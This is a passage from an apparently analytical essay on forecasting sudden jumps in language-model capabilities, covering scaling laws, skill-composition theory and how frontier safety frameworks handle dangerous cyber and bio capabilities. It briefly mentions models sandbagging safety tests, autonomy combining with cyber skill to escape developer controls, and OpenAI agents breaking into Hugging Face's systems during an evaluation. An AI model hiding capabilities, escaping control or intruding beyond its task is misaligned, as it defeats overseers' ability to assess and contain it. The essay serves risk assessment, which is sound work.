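Even the predictable trends could depend on details of the experiment. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers measure the loss on a shared sample. For CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching that sample from web text to computer code reversed which training text looked better. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one project but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer options per question, among other differences.

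Defenders of observational scaling laws can partly answer the objection raised by Lourie's results. Lourie's team studied trends based on pretraining loss, while Ruan's method uses benchmark scores and doesn't need a shared sample of text. The tasks that Lourie's team classed as sudden rises follow an S-shaped curve better than a straight line, and Ruan's method fits S-shaped curves. Some trends were missing only because the models covered too narrow a range, which is less of a problem with dozens of public models.

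However, Ruan's curve can't fit a task where scores fall and then rise as general capability grows. Lourie's 39% is therefore not a success rate for observational scaling laws, but Ruan's seven emergent tasks are too few to establish a better one. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may eventually overcome the problems they found.

### When the training method changes

A trend can also break because developers find a better way to train or use models. Ho and colleagues tested their forecasting method against such a change by extending the capability trend from September 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They chose September 2024 because it was close to the worst case for the method, so the small error counts in the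 method's favour.

Ho and colleagues found a larger change over a longer period. When they allowed the trend one change in slope, the best fit placed it in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This acceleration began several months before reasoning models appeared, so they can't have caused its start. In simulations, the method took two to three months to detect a doubling of the growth rate. It also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the simulations that had none.

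A new method can affect performance on one task far more than average performance. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on programming. A developer that trained heavily for a dangerous skill could produce a similar gap, and forecasters would get little warning of it from an average capability score.

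Ruan and colleagues fitted two curves to the GSM8K scores of the same models, one for when the models answered directly and one for when they wrote out their reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. For a model as capable as Llama 2 70B, the first curve gives 17% and the second 61%. A forecaster who had only the first curve would have underestimated accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting by 44 percentage points.

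Ruan and colleagues could predict the second curve from weak models only because they had tested those models with the new technique. An observational scaling law can therefore predict how a known method will perform on stronger models, but it can't account for a method that nobody has tried.

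## Does composition theory predict jumps better than the other methods?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test. Researchers would need to choose a task that models can't yet do and forecast the jump separately from the component skills, from fine-tuned small models, and from trends across existing models. They would then see which forecast came closest.

The papers on the rival methods mostly cite each other as related work. Snell and colleagues describe observational scaling laws as a complement to their own approach. Ruan and colleagues cite Arora and Goyal's theory of skill composition, but say their own aim is to build practical scaling laws. Liu and colleagues came closest to a forecast from components when they estimated learning curves from function vectors, but those curves gave no lead time because they used scores from the same training step.

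*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) provides the closest comparison, between an observational scaling law and a "structured capabilities" model that explains benchmark scores through several separate capabilities. On held-out data, the structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, about a fifth lower than the observational law's 1.473. On the data used for fitting, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.860 and 0.907. Separating capabilities seems to help with prediction, but the structured model's predictions don't come from the product rule, so its success supports composition theory only indirectly.

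Composition theory could help most on individual tasks, where forecasts from trends are least accurate. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Owen could predict average performance on the BIG-Bench collection from compute, but could not predict performance on individual tasks.

### What each method needs and has achieved

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | Longest demonstrated lead | Largest model tested | Known failures |
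|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | A list of skills and a success rate for each | Success rate on the composite task | None | GPT-4o, on agent tasks | Models that can't combine their skills; tasks with several routes |
| Percolation formula | Counts of entities and properties, and one run for calibration | Shift in the emergence point | None | A small transformer | Unscrambling sentences |
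| Emergence law | Checkpoints close to the jump and training examples for the task | Loss at which scores start to rise | 4.3× in compute | 13 billion parameters (70 billion in an unchecked forecast) | Two of four intervals missed |
| Repeated sampling | Up to about 100,000 answers per question | Success rate of a larger model | 2.6× in compute | 2.4 billion parameters | Multiple-choice tests |
| Observational scaling law | Benchmark scores of many models, some slightly above chance on the task | Score at a given level of capability | None without the new model's own benchmark scores | Llama 3.1 405B | Skills outside the benchmarks; new training methods |
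| Trend over release dates | Past scores and release dates | Best score on a given date | About 11 months, on tasks already above chance | Claude Opus 4.5 | Low and high forecasts 33 points apart |
| Internal precursor | A known mechanism and frequent checkpoints | Training step of the jump | 1,900 training steps | Two-layer transformers | Precursors that form for another reason |

The table gives the leads in different units, so it can't rank the methods, but it does show that composition theory is the only one with no successful advance forecast of any kind. Researchers have used the product rule to estimate what a model can already do, and the percolation formula to relate one small run to another.

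The emergence law also passed a small comparative test on OpenLLaMA's first and second series, which differ only in their training text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter versions, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second series would rise above chance on MMLU at a higher loss, meaning earlier. Their predictions for both series were accurate to within 0.1 nats. To make the same prediction with the product rule, a forecaster would have to know which skills MMLU requires and which of them the new text improved.

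Observational scaling laws require the least compute to use. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same predictions as their full set of 47.

### Where the forecasts differ

Suppose a task needs eight skills, and a model of ability s succeeds at each with probability σ(s), where σ is the logistic function. If the skills fail independently, the model completes the task with probability σ(s)⁸. A forecaster has tested two models, with abilities of −1 and 0, and wants to predict how models with abilities of 1 and 2 will do.

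A forecaster can fit a logistic trend to the two composite scores, or extend the straight line from the repeated-sampling method, which plots log(−log P) against scale.

| Ability | Each skill | Composite, by the product rule | Logistic trend | Repeated-sampling line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 73% | 8% | 36% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 36% | 99% | 21% |

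The logistic trend rises far too early because it repeats the growth between the first two models, where the odds of completing the task increase about 143-fold, at every later step. The odds actually grow 23-fold at the next step and sixfold at the one after, because skills that are already good have less room to improve. The repeated-sampling line rises too late. Forecasts made by extending a trend therefore range from 21% to 99% for the same model, depending on the curve.

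The example assumes that the product rule is true, so it can't show which forecast would be right for a real task. It does show that the methods disagree most before the jump. If the forecaster waits and fits the logistic trend to the models at abilities of 0 and 1, the trend predicts 67% at 2, where the product rule gives 36%. Fitted to the models at 1 and 2, the trend predicts 78% at 3, where the product rule gives 68%. Comparing the methods on tasks where models already do fairly well would therefore show little difference between them.

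The two fitted points are also very hard to measure. A success rate of 0.003% means about one success in 36,500 attempts. A forecaster who made 2,400 attempts with the weaker model would have a 94% chance of seeing no successes, which would leave no trend to extend.

The same 2,400 attempts could instead test each of the eight component skills 300 times. The model succeeds at each skill about a quarter of the time, so the product of the eight measured rates would have a standard error of roughly 27% of its value, which is precise enough to be usable. Højmark and colleagues prove a similar result for agent tasks, where splitting a task into necessary milestones makes the estimate less noisy.

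### What component scores can add

Component scores are most useful when one skill lags behind, as in the earlier example of four skills at 95% and a fifth at 10%. If the fifth rises to 90% and the others stay the same, the composite rises from about 8% to 73%. A forecaster who had tested all five would have seen the bottleneck beforehand and known that every ten points gained on that skill add about eight points to the composite.

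Averaging the five skills would hide this, because the mean rises only from 78% to 94% while the composite rises by 65 points. A model with all five skills at 78% would have the same average as the first model, but by the product rule it would complete the task 29% of the time instead of 8%.

Observational scaling laws can have the same problem because they add up capabilities before converting the sum into a success rate. In Ruan's formula, enough general knowledge can make up for poor programming skills, whereas under the product rule nothing makes up for lacking a skill the task requires. The method of Polo and colleagues also has this problem, even though it uses separate skills.

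A forecaster who knows which skill is the bottleneck can extrapolate that skill's success rate instead of the composite task's, which is often easier. While the composite task is still near zero, the weak skill may already have climbed from 2% to 5% to 10% over three generations of models. The forecaster can then multiply the predicted rate by the rates for the other skills.

This fails if models also perform at chance on the bottleneck skill. The forecaster would then know which skill to watch but not when it will improve, and could try fine-tuning small models on that skill alone. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work less well on tasks that combine many skills, so it might work better on the bottleneck than on the whole task. Nobody seems to have tried this.

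### Missing skills and compounding errors

The list of skills is the weakest part of any such forecast. In the five-skill example, a forecaster who left out the fifth skill would predict 81% when the true rate was 8%.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) illustrates how hard it is to infer skills from behaviour. One team created artificial agents with known abilities, and a second team used a statistical model to try to identify those abilities from the agents' results. The second team described the agent correctly in about 75% of cases.

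Some agents had no object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, but went to wherever they had last seen the reward. The statistical model wrongly rated them as having the skill. Another agent had object permanence in tasks with cups but rarely in other tasks. Because the model didn't distinguish between types of task, it rated this agent as lacking object permanence and as bad at using platforms. The designers of these simple agents knew which skills each one had, but nobody knows this for a frontier model.

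Small errors in the skill scores also compound. If each of ten scores is 2% too high, their product is 22% too high, because 1.02¹⁰ is about 1.22. With twenty skills, it is 49% too high. Independent random errors partly cancel, so ten errors of about 2% typically produce an error of only 6% in the product. Errors in the same direction are a bigger problem, and they are easy to make, for instance by testing every skill on cleaner examples than the composite task provides.

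This failed badly in the expert best-of-N method, which Phuong's team at Google DeepMind proposed for tasks on which an agent gets stuck. The agent suggests several actions at each step, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them, and a human expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert chooses the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even if the agent's top suggestion is always right, each step halves the estimate, so a ten-step task gets an estimate of about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were consistently too low and correlated little with the agents' actual success rates.

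Compounding errors in skill estimates affect a forecast of timing less than they might seem to. In the eight-skill example, overestimating every skill by 2% at an ability of 1 makes the forecast about 0.07 units of ability too early, while the success rate takes a whole unit to rise from 8% to 36%. Omitting a bottleneck can make the forecast wrong by several units.

### Bounds when the skills are not independent

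Even when skills don't fail independently, their separate success rates limit how often all of them can succeed together:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper bound holds because a model can't use all the skills successfully more often than it uses the weakest one successfully. It reaches this bound if the other skills fail only on attempts where the weakest skill also fails. It reaches the lower bound if failures of different skills overlap as little as possible.

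| Skills | Lower bound | Product rule | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 95%, one at 10% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Four at 95%, one at 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| Eight at 73% | 0% | 8% | 73% |
| Eight at 88% | 5% | 36% | 88% |

In the bottleneck example, the composite rises from at most 10% to at least 70% however the skills depend on each other, so a forecaster could predict that jump with some confidence without assuming independence. With eight middling skills, the bounds are almost useless, and the forecast depends entirely on the independence assumption. Composition theory should therefore do best on tasks with one clear bottleneck.

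The bounds apply only if every skill is necessary and the model uses each one as reliably inside the task as it did on the separate test. A model that has all the skills but can't combine them doesn't meet the second condition and may fall below the lower bound.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need a similar condition for their guarantees about agents. They measure an agent's success rate at each milestone from a prepared starting point, and assume that its success rate there in real use is no higher, whatever the agent has done before. They call this the transport assumption and point out that their audit doesn't test it. Limiting only the average success rate isn't enough if several milestones share a cause of success.

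### A fair contest

Experiments could settle the disagreement, at least for models of moderate size. Howe's work on forecasting induction provides much of the template for them.

Each team would publish its forecasts before anyone tested the larger models. The composition theory forecast must include the list of skills and the tests for them, since a team that could revise the list afterwards would always find a bottleneck. Two teams could draw up lists separately to show how much the result depends on who wrote the list.

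All teams would work from the same pre-emergence models, with the same budget for compute and sampling. They would also have to forecast any inputs that come from the future model. Ruan and colleagues used the new models' actual benchmark scores in their preregistered test, which would be an unfair advantage here. A composition team would have to predict the future model's component skills rather than measure them.

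The tasks would include some that the models never learn. Howe separates runs that might still acquire an ability with more training from runs that can't acquire it. An alarm on the first kind may be reasonable, so only the second kind gives a clean false-alarm rate. The organisers would therefore have to build tasks that can't be learned, for example by requiring a fact that they had removed from the training data. Some of these tasks should use component skills that improve anyway because other tasks need them, which would be a hard test for composition theory, as it was for Howe's precursor.

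Showing with 95% confidence that a method's false-alarm rate is below 10% would take at least 29 control tasks with no false alarms. The comparison also needs enough tasks that do emerge. If two methods were equally good, a given one would have a 1 in 16 chance of beating the other on all four of the benchmarks that Snell and colleagues used. With ten tasks, its chance of winning at least nine by luck would be about 1%.

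The baseline should be a simple trend with its curve fixed in advance, because the eight-skill example shows how much the choice of curve can matter. The organisers might add a stronger baseline, such as the method in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), which groups test questions by difficulty, extrapolates the groups that improve regularly and uses the result to predict performance on the whole test. Its average error on a 70-billion-parameter model was 1.55%. The method is presumably weak on tests where no group has begun to improve, which are the kind the contest would use.

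A contest between the methods should report lead time and false alarms as well as accuracy. Howe had planned to compare methods only by how well they ranked the runs, which would have hidden how much more warning the precursor gave than the loss rule. The contest should also define emergence as reaching a fixed score. Howe twice had to abandon a definition based on half of a run's best score, because a single outlier late in training could shift that threshold.

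### Explanation after the fact, or a guide to measurement

A sceptic could still doubt that composition theory offers many predictions to compare with those of other methods. Once a jump has happened, a researcher can nearly always explain it by naming a skill that the model must have acquired last. The shape of the performance curve does little to test that explanation, because almost any number of skills could produce a flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

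The model that completes the task 0.4% of the time could have eight skills at 50% or two skills at 6%. If every skill improves by one unit of ability, the composite score rises to 8% in the first case and 2% in the second. A second unit raises it to 36% and 11%, respectively. A forecaster can't tell from the 0.4% score which curve the model will follow, even though either curve can be fitted afterwards by choosing a suitable number of skills.

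Some of the published support for the theory is backward-looking in this way. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues simulated their curves using rounded, plausible parameter values. This was a sensible way to avoid overfitting, but a forecast needs measured parameters.

The same example is also the best argument for the theory. A tester who knew the candidate skills could distinguish 50% from 6% with a few dozen questions, and so choose between two forecasts that can't be distinguished by the composite score. In this approach, forecasters use composition theory to decide what to measure and base their forecast on the measurements.

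Composition theory also makes claims that can be tested before any jump occurs. If a task requires every skill on the list, a model can't complete the task more often than it succeeds at its weakest skill, assuming the tests are equally hard. Liu and colleagues found models learning some tasks before their supposed component skills, which means that either the list or one of the tests is wrong in those cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* notes that models get worse at some tasks as they grow. Under the product rule, this can happen only if they also get worse at one or more of the component skills, which a tester can check.

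Trends across models can suggest which skills to try first. When Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on two collections of agent tasks, their fitted formula gave heavy weight to programming on both, to general knowledge on one and to mathematical reasoning on the other. These weights reflect only correlations, and a skill that every existing model lacks would get no weight. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reviews work that predicts emerging abilities from easier proxy tasks. Composition theory implies that each proxy should test a skill the task requires.

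So far, composition theory has explained jumps better than it has forecast them. I still think component tests are worth running, because they are cheap and can expose a wrong explanation early. For example, a developer could train a small model only on the skill thought to be the bottleneck, then test it on the composite task. If the skill improved but the composite score did not, the developer would know that the list of required skills was incomplete before paying for a larger model.

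## What does this mean for anticipating dangerous capabilities?

Component tests are easy to run, but someone still has to choose which skills to test and which combinations to worry about. Suppose a model can already write code, read technical documents, search the web and plan a project, none of which would alarm anyone. If the next version also learns to work for days without losing track of its goal, every task for which the model lacked only that skill may become possible at about the same time.

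The number of skill combinations grows faster than the number of skills. Fifty skills form 2,118,760 different sets of five. A fifty-first skill can join any four of the existing ones, which adds 230,300 sets, so 2% more skills produces 11% more combinations. For sets of ten skills, the increase would be 24%.

These figures overstate the danger. Most sets don't correspond to a task anyone would want done, and most of the remaining tasks are harmless. A model might also have all five skills in a set but be unable to combine them. Still, nobody could test every set to find the dangerous ones. Testing all the sets of five from the original fifty skills would take 242 years at an hour each.

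Evaluators therefore work backwards from the harm. A threat model describes how a particular kind of attacker could cause a particular harm and what each step would require. With one test per skill, twenty threat models of five skills each require at most a hundred tests, and fewer if some skills recur. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes joint threat modelling with other developers to find the critical bottlenecks that different attackers face. Because these bottlenecks limit people, a model may make an attack possible by supplying the last skill an attacker lacks.

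Threat models cover only the paths to harm that someone has thought of. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability qualifies for close tracking only if OpenAI can identify a causal path from it to severe harm and build tests that follow that path closely. A combination of skills that nobody has imagined meets neither condition.

### What safety frameworks require

A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company looks for and what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

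OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with that capability. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while it is developing the model.

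OpenAI relies mainly on testing to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Before release, it runs automated tests on every covered model, with warning levels fixed in advance, and an internal committee can ask for deeper studies by experts. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better software or prompting may later improve the same model's performance.

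Forecasts play a smaller part. They can lead OpenAI to test a checkpoint during training, and OpenAI must add extra safeguards during development if it expects a model to reach Critical. The framework has no section on how to make these forecasts. Forecasting seems to have been more prominent in the first version, from December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists forecasting risks as one of that framework's four purposes, alongside tracking, evaluating and mitigating them.

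OpenAI does track some components. Its biology tests cover five stages of creating a threat, so a weak stage would show up separately. It also studies long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The framework notes that this ability could combine with cyber skills to let a model escape OpenAI's controls. But autonomy is only a research category, and OpenAI had not yet set milestones for it.

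In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, using whatever evidence fits the case.

Two of Anthropic's thresholds are relevant to forecasting. The first, for new biological and chemical weapons, is defined by a bottleneck skill, because a model reaches it by substituting for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier. Anthropic can count the second, for automated AI research, as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of that automation. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, so twice that rate would be equivalent to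 an 81-fold increase.

An expectation is enough to trigger that second threshold, so it does involve a forecast, but of average capability, which can rise smoothly while performance on individual tasks jumps. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of risk in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its case that misaligned models pose little risk.

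The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use early warning evaluations. DeepMind sets an alert level below each critical capability level, so that the alert goes off if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. To choose the gap between the two levels, DeepMind has to forecast how much a capability could grow between tests. If a capability jumped by more than that gap, a model could reach the critical level without first triggering the alert.

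The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most explicit forecasting duty. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to develop a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. These rules cover several of the things a scorable forecast needs. But companies choose their own method, and the code doesn't require them to record how earlier estimates turned out.

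The International AI Safety Report 2026, a non-binding assessment by an international group of experts, warns that pre-release tests don't reliably show what a model will do in real use, which is a problem for any framework that depends on such tests.

During 2026, OpenAI began to require more evidence earlier in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). These checks can catch a dangerous ability sooner after it appears, but they don't forecast it. None of the frameworks requires a developer to break each dangerous task into component skills and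 report a score for every one, and neither does the EU code.

### From High to Critical in seven months

In cybersecurity, this system gave OpenAI about seven months' warning. OpenAI first treated a model as High in that area in February 2026 and designated its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

| Date | What OpenAI reported | Time before the Critical designation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Upcoming models could reach High | Almost 9 months |
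| February 2026 | First model treated as High | About 7 months |
| Late June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol could produce parts of an attack but not a complete one | About 9 weeks |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | 25 days |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra met the Critical threshold | None |

The December warning came about two months before the first High model. It was based on results from capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles. Scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High.

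That was a sensible planning assumption, but it can't be scored as a forecast because OpenAI gave no date or probability. The statement would still have been true if the next five models had all stayed below High. The threshold was also somewhat loose. The framework defines High as removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, while the December post describes it as being able to develop new attacks on well-defended systems or help substantially with complex intrusions.

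The puzzle scores did contain information about harder tasks. If an attack needed five independent steps, each as difficult as an average puzzle, the product rule would put success at 0.1% for GPT-5 and 25% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attacks don't divide up so neatly, but they show how tripling the success rate on each step could make the whole attack more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

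The ability to work on their own for longer may have raised models' performance on many cyber tasks at once. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked the recent gains to this ability. It resembles the fifty-first skill in the count above, although OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of autonomy from that of better hacking knowledge.

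In hindsight, the evidence from June looks like the kind of warning we would expect from composition theory. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could find security flaws and produce components of an attack, but in OpenAI's tests it couldn't carry out a complete attack on its own. A forecaster could have concluded that the model had the component skills and lacked only the ability to combine them.

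But someone could have extended the trend in the same evidence and forecast slow progress. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found Sol only slightly better than GPT-5.5 and reported that it still struggled with complete attacks and well-defended targets. And if GPT-5.5 could also produce some of the parts, a warning based on parts would have come a generation early. Perhaps the best clue was that a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

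The August warning came from testing Astra itself. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. The public had 25 days' notice of the formal designation, but OpenAI had no lead time in the forecasting sense, because the model already existed. OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra that day because it didn't meet the stricter security requirements.

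Public evidence doesn't show how much of Astra's jump in capability came from stronger individual skills and how much from a better ability to combine them. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, and OpenAI built a newer version of the benchmark in case the model had seen the answers in training. Experts also found that Astra could discover several unknown flaws and combine them into a complete attack, which looks like composition. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes Astra as better than Sol at finding flaws and at exploiting them.

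OpenAI's rules also lagged behind the model. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, 11 days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision. At the end of September, almost four weeks after the designation, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

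### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the composite task usually involves a person who does the physical work and a model that gives advice. OpenAI's High threshold reflects this, since a model meets it by giving meaningful help to someone with basic technical training. Testing the model alone can't fully establish whether it meets that threshold.

In one randomised laboratory trial, researchers gave some of 153 novices access to AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. Of those with access to a model, 5.2% completed the full task, compared with 6.6% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a post hoc analysis, the researchers estimated that access to a model multiplied success on a typical step by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

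Neither result supports a firm conclusion. The percentages are consistent with four successes among 77 people and five among 76, so one more success in the first group would have almost erased the difference. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%. The single-step result uses more of the data, but its interval includes no effect and some harm.

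Multiplying the steps makes the uncertainty much larger. Suppose a full task had three independent steps and a model had the same effect on each. If the model made success at each step 1.4 times as likely, complete success would be 2.7 times as likely. At the lower end of the interval, it would be 0.4 times as likely, and at the upper end 18 times. The trial therefore can't distinguish a model that hinders from one that helps a great deal.

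A bottleneck could reconcile the two results. If novices fail mostly at manual work that a model can't do for them, better advice on the other steps would hardly affect the full task. Better instructions for the manual work, or equipment that automated it, could then remove the bottleneck and make the full task much easier. The trial doesn't show that this happened. Measuring success rates for each step, with and without a model, could test the idea if the groups were large enough.

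The models in the trial are also more than a year old, so a null result for them is weak evidence about those released in late 2026. Developers have been more cautious about the risk than one would expect from the trial alone. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, further tests and more work with outside experts.

### Monitoring components as a policy

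Developers could extend their current practices into a policy of component monitoring. They would list the skills each threat model requires, test each one regularly, and raise an alarm when the last weak skill approaches a useful level.

Theories of skill composition would mainly help developers focus their testing. A skill that appears in many threat models, as long-range autonomy probably does, should be tested often even if it is harmless alone. Developers could also use component scores to identify which step of a dangerous task a model still fails, and so which safeguards to prepare.

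Once a new model exists, a developer can usually test the full task directly, so monitoring component skills helps only if the full test is slow, expensive or too dangerous to run. To get earlier warning, the developer must predict a model's component scores before training it, or test checkpoints early enough in the training run to act on the results. No published method has done this for a dangerous composite task.

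False alarms would be common even with a fairly good method. Suppose a developer monitors 20 dangerous tasks, and the next model will be able to do two of them. An alarm that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly goes off for 10% of the others would produce, on average, 1.8 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones. Howe's precursor gave a false alarm every time its component formed for another reason.

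How much this matters depends on what a company does after an alarm. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. Delays can also set a company back. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies. A company that took such steps after every false alarm would soon start ignoring alarms. Responding only with a direct test of the full task would take much less compute and time, and OpenAI's two-stage system of automated tests and expert studies already allows for that.

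Missed routes are harder to control than false alarms. Højmark's team found that agents often reach a goal in ways the evaluator didn't plan for, so an agent that scores low on a listed component may still succeed. The missing skill might also come from a human attacker, a software tool or another company's model. The full task could then become possible without any change in the scores the developer is watching. Small risks also add up. If a developer has overlooked ten dangerous routes and each has an independent 5% chance of opening with the next model, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

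Some models might also hide a skill. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use, as an area for research. A model could probably hide a single component skill more easily than a pattern of abilities, though a developer that tests many components could look for inconsistent scores.

Finally, the lead has to be longer than the time it takes to build safeguards. The events of 2026 give a rough idea of that time:

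- OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its protections before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security.
- After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.
- On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.
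- Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks came on top of earlier safety work. Mathur reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to such projects.

A warning a few days ahead would have been too late for any of these measures. A company that already knows what it needs to build seems to need at least one or two months, and governments writing new rules would need far longer. The best small-model forecasts have leads equal to five to eleven months of compute growth. That would be early enough in theory, but new post-training methods can use up such a lead within weeks.

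### Removing a skill from the training data

A developer that can't predict when a dangerous combination will appear might try to prevent it by removing one component from the training data. Complete removal is difficult because some examples will get through any filter applied to a very large dataset, but Okawa and colleagues suggest that complete removal may not be necessary.

They tested how many examples their coloured-shapes model needed to learn an attribute by varying the number of training pictures in one class from 0 to 300 and leaving the other classes unchanged. With large blue circles, the model quickly learned to change colour after about ten examples. With large red triangles, it learned to change shape only once the number of examples passed a threshold. The model also needed more examples to draw new combinations than to draw the classes it had trained on.

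They infer from this that a filter may work even if it misses some harmful examples, as long as it leaves fewer than the model needs to learn the skill. If the same were true of language models, a developer could estimate the threshold for a dangerous skill and filter the training data to keep the number of harmful examples safely below it.

This is weak evidence about large models, first because nobody knows how the threshold would scale. Ten pictures were about 0.2% of a dataset of 5,000. If the threshold is a fixed share of the data, it would be 20 billion tokens in a training set of ten trillion, and almost any filter could leave less than that. If the model instead needs a fixed number of examples, ten documents might be enough, and no filter could reliably keep them out.

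Training time also matters. The same paper reports that a diffusion model needs many more training steps to combine concepts that are rare in its data. A skill that seems absent after a fixed amount of training may appear with more training, and frontier developers train their models for much longer than people train small image models.

The shapes were also unusually easy to filter. Large blue circles were the only blue objects in the training data, so removing them removed the colour entirely. Dangerous knowledge, by contrast, overlaps with ordinary science and programming, and OpenAI points out that cyberattack and cyberdefence often use the same techniques. Composition theory suggests that a language model might rebuild a filtered skill from the related skills that remain. A user could also put the missing information in the prompt or, with an open model, add it through fine-tuning.

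A more useful experiment would be to train language models of several sizes on text after filtering out different proportions of the material about a harmless subject. If larger models learned the subject from fewer remaining examples, a filter strict enough for one generation of models might fail for the next.
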